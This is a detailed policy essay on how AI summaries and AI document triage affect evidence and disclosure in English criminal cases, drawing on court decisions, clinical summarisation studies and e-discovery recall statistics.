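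An AI summary fits neither section well. It does not qualify under section 117 by itself, because a language model is not a person and has no personal knowledge. Section 129 seems closer, since a summary depends on what people wrote in the chat, but it requires proof only that the information put into the machine was accurate, not that the machine processed it correctly. If the prosecution proved that every message in the chat was true, it would satisfy section 129 even if the summary attributed the complainant's threats to the defendant. A court would probably still insist on seeing the messages, and could exclude the summary as unfair.

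Someone can also present AI-written text as a person's own words. In R v Gibson, decided by the Court of Appeal in September 2026, a police officer had uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot, a commercial AI assistant. The officer asked it for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", one that would produce the highest sentence and make a judge weep (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*). A victim personal statement tells the court how a crime has affected the victim. The prosecution relied on this one at the sentencing hearing.

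As far as the published instructions show, Copilot did what the officer asked. Evidence that it was working correctly would not have rebutted the complaint, which was about how the officer had used it. The court gave a stark warning about AI in criminal proceedings.

Police in England and Wales had already paused the use of AI in court statements by June because of concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, reports that there were also concerns about where the words had come from.

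A court cannot ask about AI unless it knows that someone used it. Lawal and colleagues want police reports and witness statements to carry a note whenever someone has used AI to produce them. Civil courts may introduce such a requirement first. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has recommended a declaration about AI use for witness statements and expert reports.

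### The line between captured and generated evidence

When the Ministry of Justice asked whether to change the presumption, it proposed that any new rule cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. Its examples were not meant to be complete.

| Inside the proposed reform | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Texts, emails and social media posts |
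| Software that detects fraud or plagiarism | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports based on entries in a device, such as a hospital's handheld units | Breathalyser readouts |
| | Mobile phone extraction reports |

The Ministry favoured a narrow scope because section 69, if Parliament simply restored it, could now cover every text message and email chain in a criminal trial. Lawal and colleagues also support the line between captured and generated evidence because they don't want courts to have to certify that a phone was working each time somebody produces a message from it. They would count face matches, number-plate matches and logs from electronic door systems as generated. In their view, camera footage is captured evidence, but if software searches the footage and reports a firearm, that report is generated.

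Two of the Ministry's exclusions don't fit its principle. Forensic software makes a phone extraction report by reading the phone's storage, decoding the data and arranging it for a person to read. Mason argues that the report is only as accurate as the software, that forensic tools have bugs like any others, and that someone should validate both the tool and its output. If the software converted a message's time wrongly, the words would still be right, but a reply might appear to come before the message that provoked it.

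This exclusion could matter more as the tools change. According to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026), police are developing tools with the technology company Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse data from phones. A report from such a tool might include AI labels or summaries alongside the messages. If the law excluded all phone extraction reports, it might exempt those additions from scrutiny simply because they appeared in one.

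Breathalyser readouts are not captured evidence either, because the machine calculates the figure. The Home Office approves the machines and technicians can calibrate them, which is a good case for leniency, but one based on testing rather than on whether the evidence was captured. In EMM Legal's *Hard Cases Make Bad Laws* (2025), Joe Nahal-Macdonald asks why the reform should protect breathalysers when many defence solicitors would like to challenge them.

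Nahal-Macdonald also raises the harder case of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service. From April 2020, French and Dutch authorities passed EncroChat data to Britain's National Crime Agency, and prosecutors used it against hundreds of offenders. Messages between criminals are captured evidence under the Ministry's definition, yet the defence fought bitterly over the secret technology used to obtain them. Nahal-Macdonald thinks prosecutors might never have brought these cases under section 69, because they would have had to prove that somebody else's secret system was "operating properly", and he asks what "properly" would have meant. He concludes that ministers should not rush to change the law. But his example also shows that classifying evidence as captured does not remove the need to ask how it was captured.

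Lawal and colleagues would grade systems within the generated category by how complex they are, how much their output needs human interpretation, and how well an independent body regulates them.

| Tier | Examples | What the prosecution would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Complex probabilistic systems | Face recognition, generative AI, risk assessment | Training data sources, error rates for different groups of people, published validation studies and expert evidence |
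| Semi-automated technologies | Software that flags drivers using phones, analysis of mixed DNA samples | Proof that operators followed the manufacturer's procedures, after which a rebuttable presumption would apply |
| Regulated, rule-based devices | Breathalysers, body cameras | Proof of operation within the manufacturer's guidelines, such as a calibration certificate |

A tiered approach is better than a single line because it asks for more proof where a system's output is harder to check. An AI summary would fall in the top tier. Horizon is harder to place because it followed fixed rules, like the devices in the bottom tier, but it was huge, and no regulator had approved it as a source of evidence. If a court had put it in the middle tier, the Post Office might have gained a presumption by showing that it had followed Fujitsu's procedures. Body cameras are also hard to place, because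 Lawal and colleagues elsewhere treat their footage as captured evidence, outside the reform altogether. They accept that the middle tier is "vast and shifting" and want courts to assess systems case by case.

Any general rule will produce some awkward cases, but that alone is not a reason to have no rule. Courts could reduce the difficulty by starting with the disputed fact instead of the type of document. For example, the extraction software may hardly matter if the parties disagree about what a message said, but its handling of time matters if they disagree about when somebody sent it. Mason similarly proposes that the parties first agree on which electronic evidence is undisputed, and that the court then order technical disclosure and expert evaluation for the rest.

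### AI output that never becomes evidence

All of these lines concern evidence. Lawal and colleagues' definition of software-generated evidence covers only information "intended to be relied upon as evidence of a fact". Most police and prosecution uses of AI have other purposes, such as summary or triage (using software to decide which items people will read first, or at all).

One can argue that this output enjoys a presumption in practice, even though no rule gives it one. The argument has five premises:

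1. AI output can determine which material investigators and prosecutors read, and how much of it.
2. They will normally act on the output without checking all of it against the source, because full checking would use up the time that the software saves.
3. The rules of evidence test only what a party puts before the court.
4. Nobody puts a triage score or a working summary before the court.
5. The defence can rarely show that the output was wrong, because it usually sees neither the output nor the item that the software missed.

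People will therefore treat the output as correct unless contrary evidence appears, and such evidence is unlikely to appear. A defendant can at least try to rebut the legal presumption in open court.

Suppose the complainant in an assault case texted a friend that he planned to start the fight. Police seize the complainant's phone, and a language model summarises the conversation as one about plans for the evening. The disclosure officer copies the summary into the schedule, the prosecutor sees no reason to open the messages, and the defendant does not know they exist. All the exhibits at trial are genuine, and the jury convicts without anyone having asked whether the software worked.

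Some decisions never reach a court. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026), investigators may close an investigation without referring it to prosecutors if there is too little evidence. If an AI summary of a phone's messages omits the one that supports a victim's account, the investigator may close the case for lack of evidence even though the evidence is on the phone. Because no one is charged, there will be no defendant to complain and no trial at which the message might emerge.

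The argument's legal claims are sound. Sections 117 and 129 govern admissibility in criminal proceedings, and the presumption helps a party who presents a computer record to a court. The claim that people will not check is about behaviour and will be truer of some offices than others. The claim about the defence also depends on practice. Ministers have accepted in principle that prosecutors should reveal more about their tools, and experts quoted in Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* expect the reforms to change what prosecutors and defence lawyers dispute.

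A prosecutor could reply that "presumption" is the wrong word, because a legal presumption sets out what a court should accept, and no law requires an officer to accept a summary. If the complainant's message might assist the defence, the prosecution should disclose it regardless of the software's output, and the defence can ask the court to order disclosure under section 8. If a failure to disclose is discovered, the judge can exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair, or stop the case.

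The Horizon appeals support part of this reply. Lawal and colleagues quote R v Hamilton, which records that the Post Office accepted a duty to investigate the accuracy of Horizon data where its reliability was essential to the prosecution. They argue that prosecutors should disclose software malfunctions because these are themselves important evidence for the defence. A modest extension of that argument would require a prosecutor who knows that a search tool has missed important messages to disclose that too. But the Post Office's concession concerned data that it had put before the court, and the court in Hamilton did not have to decide what duties a prosecutor has to the defence when software only helped to choose what people read.

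These safeguards also depend on somebody discovering the omission. A defendant who has never heard of a message can hardly show the reasonable cause that section 8 requires. The power to exclude unfair evidence can remove evidence from the prosecution's case, but it cannot supply a message that nobody has found. Nahal-Macdonald argues that people who hide evidence will ignore the law whatever it is, which may be a fair point about the Post Office. But an honest officer with a bad summary would disclose the message if he knew about it, so a clearer duty or a more severe penalty would help only if it made him check.

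The best reply is that the problem predates AI. An officer who skims a thousand messages and misses one also makes a decision that no rule of evidence tests. The argument does not show that software is worse than he is, and software could be better. But a lawyer can ask the officer in court what he read and why he thought it irrelevant, while an officer who relied on a summary may know only that it did not mention the message. A flaw in a widely used tool could also affect many cases in the same way. On the other hand, an independent expert can run the tool on test documents and count its mistakes, if the police record which version they used and what they asked it to do.

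Courts can examine AI output before a trial if the police need a judge's permission to act on it. Lawal and colleagues describe an Ohio murder case in which police used a face-recognition match to obtain a search warrant. The judge compared the match to an anonymous tip and held that it was not enough to justify the search, so the prosecution could not use the alleged murder weapon that officers had found. An officer in England and Wales does not need a judge's permission to decide that a message is irrelevant.

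## What AI summaries leave out

An officer may decide that a message is irrelevant after reading only a summary of it. Ministers want AI to write the descriptions in disclosure schedules, so it matters how often AI summaries omit something important, and whether they omit more than the people who write schedules now do.

### What counts as an omission

Every summary leaves things out, but an omission is an error only when the reader needed the missing information. Medical researchers, who have tested AI summaries heavily, use a similar standard. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a 2025 study of AI-written instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts something as an omission only if it was in the reference text, clinically important and necessary for safe and effective care.

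Suppose the complainant in an assault case texts a friend to suggest meeting at the pub at eight. He adds that if the defendant turns up, he will probably hit the defendant first, and asks the friend to bring a phone charger.

| Possible summary | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They arrange to meet at the pub at eight. | Omission error | It leaves out the plan to hit the defendant |
| They arrange to meet at the pub at eight, and the complainant says he will hit the defendant. | Distortion | It turns a conditional "probably" into a firm intention |
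| They arrange to meet at the pub at eight, and the complainant says he will bring a knife. | Hallucination | Nothing in the messages supports the knife |
| They arrange to meet at the pub at eight, and the complainant says he will probably hit the defendant first if he turns up. | Legitimate compression | It leaves out only the charger |

These types overlap, since the distortion here comes from leaving words out. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists "clinically consequential omission" as one kind of hallucination, while other researchers count omissions and hallucinations separately. Anyone buying a summary tool therefore needs to know whether its advertised hallucination rate includes omissions.

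A low hallucination rate can also be a sign that a model's summaries leave out information. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* (2024) tested three models on the records of intensive care patients in Ireland. The researchers found four hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and none in those from ChatGPT and Llama 2. But the ChatGPT and Llama 2 summaries were less comprehensive, and the researchers thought they contained fewer hallucinations because they included fewer statements that could be wrong.

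The Code of Practice requires each description in a schedule of unused material to contain enough detail for the prosecutor to decide whether to inspect the item before deciding whether to disclose it.

That decision depends partly on what the defence will be, and the police usually write the schedule before anyone knows. According to the Home Office, the schedules go to the prosecutor with the case file to inform the charging decision. The defence statement comes later. Suppose a suspect called Dan refuses to answer questions, and a witness's phone contains the message "just seen Dan at the station", sent at the time of the fight. A summary of that phone could reasonably leave the message out. If Dan's defence statement later says he was at the station, the same summary now has a serious omission error.

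After receiving a defence statement, police could use AI to rewrite thousands of schedule entries quickly, with the statement included in its instructions. No police force would do this by hand. But somebody would have to order the rewrite, and the statement would have to arrive in time and contain enough detail. Leveson found that defence statements are often late or inadequate.

### How summaries lose material

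A language model learns from its training that summaries normally cover the main topics, but a disclosable fact is often a passing remark. A summary of 3,000 messages, mostly about football and lifts home, could leave out a single threat and still look like most good summaries.

Summaries of long documents are more likely to omit important facts. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software often splits a long document into batches, summarises each batch and then summarises the summaries. If each stage kept 95% of the important facts, about 90% would reach the final version. Splitting can also separate messages that make sense only together. One batch might end with "shall I go for him if he comes?" and the next might begin with a friend's reply, "yeah, do it". A summary of the second batch could record only that the friend agreed to something.

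The instructions given to the model can cause omissions too. An officer investigating a suspect's threats might ask for a summary of the suspect's hostility towards the complainant. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would leave out the complainant's threats towards the suspect. A neutral request for "anything relevant to the assault" is better, but the model then has to infer what might be relevant. The officer could reduce the risk by also asking for anything that supports self-defence, mistaken identity or an alibi, but would still miss a defence he had not thought of.

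Summaries can also miss coded language. If two friends call a knife "the umbrella", a summary saying that one of them will bring an umbrella is accurate but useless. An officer might know the code from an interview or another phone, but the model has only the text and instructions it was given. Fisher made a similar point about schedules in his review. He thought a person's wider knowledge of a case might help them pick out important details, and that this would be harder for an AI model.

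### Tests on clinical notes

Omissions take a lot of work to measure, because somebody has to read the whole source, decide what mattered and look for each point in the summary. Automatic scores take less work, and often compare the wording of an AI summary with that of a summary written by a person. Dropping the word "not" hardly changes such a score, although it reverses the meaning. Deschepper, in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, warns that automatic measures often fail to capture whether a summary is relevant and safe.

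In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly varying the instructions or the steps in the process. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

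The doctors found 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major, among 49,590 transcript sentences, a rate of 3.45%. They also found 191 hallucinations, 84 of them major, among 12,999 sentences in the notes, a rate of 1.47%. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But there were so many more omissions that they still accounted for more than three times as many major errors.

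The 3.45% figure also makes omissions look rarer than they were, because it is a share of every sentence in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk that no doctor would want in a note. The share of important sentences that went missing must have been higher. The 450 notes averaged almost two major omissions for every three notes. This average doesn't describe any particular product, because it mixes good set-ups with bad ones, and one experiment began with a deliberately faulty note.

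The differences between set-ups were large, even though the model was the same throughout.

| How GPT-4 produced the 25 notes | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with a template and brief style rules | 24 | 114 |
| A revised template and more detailed style rules | 10 | 74 |
| A first step that extracted a list of facts, then a note | 47 | 188 |
| Output in a fixed, form-like structure, first version | 61 | 130 |
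| The same structure after several rounds of improvement | 0 | 54 |

The third row shows that adding a stage to the process can make summaries worse. Extracting the facts first roughly doubled the major omissions compared with the set-up in the first row, and raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. The last row is the study's most encouraging result because it suggests that careful design can remove most of the serious gaps.

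These results are not good grounds for expecting zero major omissions in use. The researchers compared versions on the same consultations, so they may have partly fitted their instructions to those cases. The sample of 25 notes was also small. A set-up that produced a major omission in one note out of ten would still have about a 7% chance of producing none in 25 notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing such a product, although they published their instructions and reported their failures as well as their successes.

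A doctor's consultation is also easier to summarise than the messages on a suspect's phone. It has a familiar structure of symptoms, history, medication and plan, and the improved instructions told the model to record details such as drug doses and which symptoms the patient did not have. Nobody can write an equally complete list of what to record from a suspect's messages before knowing what the defence will be.

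### Comparisons with people

The clinical evidence does not show that either models or people write clearly better notes. In the study by Asgari's team, notes that clinicians wrote from the same kind of transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), evaluators rated AI notes lower than doctors' notes for completeness (4.00 against 4.16 out of 5) and, by a wider margin, for correctness (4.52 against 4.90). *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 hospital visits. It found that both models could write accurate summaries but sometimes left out clinically relevant information, and that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

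*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, describes more favourable results from Van Veen and colleagues, in which AI summaries were as good as those of medical experts 45% of the time and better 36% of the time. It also describes a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 studies, only two of which had tested a model on data from an independent institution or population. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Because the rates vary so widely, a result for one tool and one kind of document is weak evidence about other tools or documents.

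### Lost qualifications

A summary can include the right fact but omit the words that limited it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked whether their conclusions were broader than those in the originals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into advice.

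According to one original abstract, a diabetes drug given weekly at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. In its summary, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

The researchers asked for summaries of 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. They tried both a plain request and one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

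| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Summaries with a broad conclusion, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The request for accuracy made summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why, though they suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely. In the clinical study, one of the weaker sets of instructions described every decision as "life or death". The set that replaced it dropped that phrase and gave more specific directions, such as to preserve quantities and include important negatives, and it produced fewer omissions. A police force would probably get better summaries by telling a model exactly what to keep than by telling it to be careful.

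The same tendency could matter a great deal in a criminal case. If a witness texts "I think it might have been Dan but it was dark", a summary that says she identified Dan omits the uncertainty that helps him. But the percentages do not apply directly to criminal cases, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader conclusions were false, and putting a chat into the present tense may do no harm.

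The researchers also compared AI summaries with the summaries that experts had written of 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts', which were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain one. But these experts were specialists writing for other specialists, whereas police disclosure officers often have little experience and thousands of items to describe.

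### Using a second model to find the gaps

One safeguard is to give a second model both the source and the summary and ask what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of this task. It gave 14 models original poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, along with copies missing about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and asked them to list exactly what had been deleted. The score, out of 100, rewards finding missing items and penalises naming items that are still there.

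Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score, 71.2, when it was set to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came next with 69.6. Both scored over 95 on the numbers, but no model scored above 40 on the code.

Models spotted additions much more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. The researchers suspect this is because language models work by relating pieces of text to each other, and a gap contains no text to relate. Putting a marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. Models also did worse when there were fewer deletions, which is worrying for a checker that must notice a single missing sentence.

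Checking a summary differs from the test. In the test, the rest of the text is identical, so ordinary file-comparison software could find every deleted line. A summary leaves out almost every line of the source, and the checker has to judge which of them mattered. However, a single omitted threat might stand out more than a missing line of verse.

Still, the result suggests a better way to use a second model. An officer could ask it to list every threat in the source and then look for each one in the summary, rather than ask it what is missing. Models are good at finding things that are present in a text. This method works only for the kinds of fact that somebody thinks to list.

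### Whether newer models do better

The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before. Developers have since released much more capable ones, so the error rates in these experiments are not a fair estimate for a tool that police might buy in 2027.

However, more capable models did not always write more faithful summaries in the past. Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025 overgeneralised more than the older ones. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with 41 broad conclusions from the 100 medical abstracts. Claude models did best overall, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts, but their count of broad conclusions still rose from 19 for Claude 2 to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that companies may have trained newer models to give the confident, widely applicable answers that people tend to rate highly. Extra reasoning,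 which is now common, raised scores in AbsenceBench by only 7.9%.

A police force therefore needs test results for the version it is using, on documents like its own. It should repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model and, as the clinical experiments show, when somebody changes the instructions.

### Small error rates across a whole case

An AI tool that rarely omits a fact from a single summary can still easily omit one somewhere in a case. Suppose ten items in an investigation each contain a disclosable fact, and each item's AI summary has a 2% chance of omitting it. If the errors are independent, the chance that the summaries keep all ten facts is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of losing at least one is about 18%. With 100 such items, that chance rises to about 87%.

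Errors are often not independent. If all ten facts depend on the same code word, the model may lose all of them or none. The chance of losing at least one could then be as low as 2%, but the defence would lose all ten at once. The expected number of lost facts is 0.2 whether or not the errors are independent, but dependent errors concentrate the losses in fewer cases. However, if the same fact appears in several items with different wording, one good summary may be enough to save it.

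Running the software twice and comparing the results would catch some random errors. If each run had an independent 2% chance of dropping a fact, both would drop it once in 2,500 times. But a model that misinterprets a code word on the first run will probably misinterpret it on the second. When Peters and Chin-Yee repeated their tests on some models, their tendency to overgeneralise did not change significantly.

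To keep the chance of losing any of the ten facts below 1%, a tool's error rate for each item would have to be about 0.1%. A test of 100 items is too small to establish this, because even a tool with a true error rate of 1% would get through it without a mistake more than a third of the time. A force would need to test about 3,000 items without a single loss to be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher than 0.1%.

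### The plan for AI-written schedule entries

Two reviews recommended that police and prosecutors use technology to write schedules. Fisher wanted the Code of Practice to provide for technology that helps to create "modern, resource-efficient schedules". Leveson recommended AI tools that would write "clear, context-rich summaries" of the listed material, but only after successful pilots and a positive evaluation.

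In its July 2026 response, the Home Office supported the aim of both recommendations and promised to take them forward "with modifications". It said it would work with police and prosecutors to introduce the tools in phases, starting with pilots. People would oversee the tools, and before any wider use, officials would check that the output was accurate, consistent and fit for purpose in real working conditions.

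The Home Office was more confident about the timetable in its news story of the same month. It announced that PoliceAI, the new national centre, would pilot tools that automatically summarise digital material, "with a view to scaling across all police forces in 2027". The centre has £75 million of government funding. Al Murray, its interim director, said that police would get rigorously tested tools, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures and does not explain how the centre will test for omissions.

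The two documents are compatible if the pilots go well. But the evaluation of the pilots should determine whether national use goes ahead, and setting a target date for national use puts pressure on that evaluation. The announcement also emphasises the "countless hours" that investigators will save, and time saved is much easier to measure than missing facts. A pilot could look like a success because it saved a lot of time, even if nobody had compared the summaries with the messages.

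HM Revenue and Customs had tried generative AI for scheduling in some cases before Fisher reported in March 2025. Fisher supported the technology but was wary of hallucinations. He wrote that the aim should be to reduce the administrative burden without inadvertently hiding important information from the defence.

For some material, a simpler alternative is a metadata schedule, which lists details that ordinary software can copy from each file, such as the author, date, recipients and subject line. Fisher heard that software could produce one for a very large case in a few hours, and the government has agreed to amend the Code to allow such schedules alongside written descriptions. The software copies these details without guessing what matters, so it cannot hallucinate. But an email with the subject "Friday" could contain anything, and text messages do not have subject lines. Metadata is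 therefore most useful for marginally relevant items and for giving the defence an early overview.

### The schedules that people write now

AI-written schedule entries could be imperfect and still be better than the present ones. In 2017 inspectors looked at the disclosure of unused material in 146 Crown Court cases and found almost a quarter of the schedules "wholly inadequate". The Home Office still says that the quality of schedules can vary significantly between agencies and police forces.

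Thorough review can take years. In 2015 the City of London Police began investigating a suspected investment scam worth about £70 million. A full-time member of staff and a deputy reviewed almost 11,000 items and wrote around ten lines about each. They signed off the last schedule in 2023. Few forces could do this for an ordinary case, and a defendant should not have to wait eight years for the review to finish.

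Officers with less time write short or generic entries that omit far more than a typical AI summary would. An entry that reads "4,000 messages between the complainant and friends" leaves out any threats those messages contain. Even a mediocre AI summary of each conversation would give the prosecutor and the defence more information than they have now.

But a prosecutor can tell when an entry is vague. If it reads "messages between the complainant and friends", he knows that he has learned nothing about their contents and may ask to see them. An entry that reads "the complainant and a friend arrange to meet at the pub at eight" looks complete even if it leaves something out, so he has no reason to open the conversation. An AI schedule could therefore contain fewer omissions than a human one, but some of them could be harder to notice. How much this matters depends on whether the people who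 check the entries read the original messages.

The pilots could measure what summaries leave out by having officers and software describe the same items from finished cases, including some in which disclosable material emerged late. Defence lawyers could then compare each description with the original, without knowing whether an officer or the software wrote it, and count the facts it omitted. Prosecutors could read only the descriptions and say which items they would have opened.

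## Documents missed when AI sorts the material

In a large case, software often selects the documents to be summarised. If it discards a conversation, no summary can include it, however good the summary tool is.

### How software sorts documents

Keyword search is the oldest method. The software extracts the text from each file and builds an index showing which documents contain which words. An investigator types in a word and gets every document that contains it. He can widen the search to related forms, so that "pay" also finds "paying", or narrow it to documents from certain dates or those where two words appear close together. If he searched for "knife" and "kill" in an assault case, he would miss "I'll do him on Friday", a threat in which "kill" was misspelled, and a photograph of a handwritten note if the software couldn't extract its text.

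In technology-assisted review, a classifier learns from a sample of documents that lawyers have marked, then scores the rest. In a version called continuous active learning, the lawyers read the highest-scoring documents next, and the software revises its scores as they go. They stop when the highest-scoring unread documents are rarely relevant. This method depends on the early decisions. If the lawyers dismiss the first few threats as banter, the software will rank similar messages lower.

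A lawyer writes instructions describing the case and what counts as relevant, and the software gives them to a language model with each document in turn. The model returns a label such as "highly relevant", "marginal" or "not relevant". Nobody has to mark thousands of examples, and another lawyer can read the instructions and criticise them. But, as with summaries, the model may label the complainant's threats "not relevant" if the instructions mention only the suspect's.

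Agencies can use any of these methods to set the order in which people read documents or to exclude some documents from human review. Fisher's review of disclosure described the first approach at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), where software ranked documents by how likely they were to meet the disclosure test and a person then considered each one. A bad ranking wastes reviewers' time, but it causes them to miss evidence only if they stop before the end.

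### Recall, precision and elusion

Three measures describe how well a search has worked:

- **Recall** = disclosable documents selected ÷ all disclosable documents in the collection
- **Precision** = disclosable documents selected ÷ all documents selected
- **Elusion rate** = disclosable documents discarded ÷ all documents discarded

Suppose a fraud case has 4 million documents, roughly the average the Home Office gives, and 4,000 of them are disclosable. Software selects 100,000 for people to read and discards the other 3.9 million. All of these figures except the 4 million are invented.

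| | Disclosable | Not disclosable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 3,600 | 96,400 | 100,000 |
| Discarded | 400 | 3,899,600 | 3,900,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,996,000 | 4,000,000 |

The AI finds 3,600 of the 4,000 disclosable documents, so recall is 90%. Precision is 3.6%, so the officers will read about 28 documents for each disclosable one. The AI misses 400 disclosable documents among the 3,900,000 it does not select, an elusion rate of about 0.01%.

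The prosecution could truthfully tell the court that the software was right about 99.99% of the documents it discarded, although it missed 400 that the defence should have had. Overall accuracy is just as misleading, because software that discarded everything would be right about 99.9% of this collection without finding any relevant documents. Recall, the share of relevant documents that the software finds, matters most to a defendant.

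Even recall gives every document equal weight. The 400 missed documents might be copies of emails among the 3,600 found, or include the only record of a meeting that clears the defendant.

An agency can usually raise recall by selecting more documents, but this lowers precision and adds to the reading. In R v Akle, the Court of Appeal held that a prosecutor should resolve doubts about the disclosure test in the defence's favour. The court was not considering software, but the same principle would favour a cutoff that selects more documents.

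### What a random sample can show

In a real case, nobody would know that the software had missed 400 disclosable documents. The usual check is to read a random sample of the documents it discarded. If officers read 1,500 of the 3.9 million discarded documents, they would find 0.15 disclosable ones on average. The chance of finding none is (1 − 400/3,900,000)^1,500, or about 86%, so the check would probably not reveal that any had been missed.

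The software could have missed thousands of disclosable documents even though the officers found none in their sample of 1,500. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for the elusion rate, the share of rejected documents that are disclosable, at the point where a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For a sample of 1,500, that limit is about 0.2%, or about 7,800 documents in a pile of this size. The sample therefore cannot rule out a recall of 32%, which is the share of disclosable documents the software would have found if it had identified 3,600 and missed 7,800.

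To show with the same confidence that no more than 400 were missing, they would have to read about 29,200 discarded documents and find no missed ones. At a minute each, that would take about 490 hours. Software that had missed 400 would probably fail this test, because a sample of that size would contain three of the missed documents on average.

These calculations also assume that the officers recognise every disclosable document they read. If they overlooked a third of those documents, the upper limit from the smaller sample would rise from 7,800 to about 11,700.

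Small samples can still catch gross failures. If one in every hundred discarded documents were disclosable, a sample of 1,500 would almost certainly include some of them. Officers can also sample more heavily just below the cutoff, where a classifier's near misses should be. Another option is to check whether the software selects disclosable documents that were found in other ways. This last check takes little effort, but documents already found may be easier to find than the rest.

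Checking a sample of the documents that the software discarded cannot reveal files it never opened. To catch that error, someone has to compare the number of files on the seized devices with the number in the review system.

### Studies of human and machine review

For years the main evidence for assisted review came from tests held in 2009 by the Text Retrieval Conference, a US programme that compares search methods. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack used the results in a 2011 article to argue that technology-assisted review "can be more effective and more efficient than exhaustive manual review". The tests used 569,034 emails, of which between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant, depending on the topic. The results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. These were good results for such rare documents, but the searches still missed between about 14% and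 31% of the relevant emails.

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of two tools from the software company Relativity, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the US opioid industry. The older tool was a classifier. Junior contract lawyers read the documents it suggested, and a document counted as found only if they agreed that it was responsive, meaning that it fell within the terms of the search. The newer tool used a language model, and its label was final. A subject expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them responsive.

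Measured against the expert's judgments, the language model had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while the classifier and the lawyers together had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the gap came mostly from the lawyers, who had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert thought responsive. No tool could recover those documents when the lawyers made the final decision. The results changed when both tools had to follow the same rule.

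| Who made the final decision | Recall with the language model | Recall with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |
| The contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |

The classifier in the top row reached 97.2% recall by suggesting 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, whereas the language model's recall and precision imply that it selected only about 22%. The top row therefore does not show that the classifier was better. When Cormack and Grossman compared the tools at equal numbers of documents, the differences were within the margin of error. They also tested a classifier that learned from just 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions. It performed about as well as the language model, and an ordinary computer could train it in eight seconds once the documents were in a suitable form.

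The researchers have a stake in this result because they developed the cheaper method. But they used Redgrave's own data, and their main point follows from simple arithmetic. Comparing one program alone with another program plus people cannot show which program is better.

The study's findings about people are more troubling. The expert also rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers had accepted. One way to measure agreement is to divide the number of documents that both reviewers select by the number that at least one selects. The lawyers and the expert scored 0.32 out of 1. The language model scored 0.42 against the expert when only its two most confident labels counted as selections, but 0.28 on the more generous setting that gave it 88% recall. In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35. An archivist who reviewed the same documents twice scored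 only 0.60 to 0.81 when his two sets of selections were compared.

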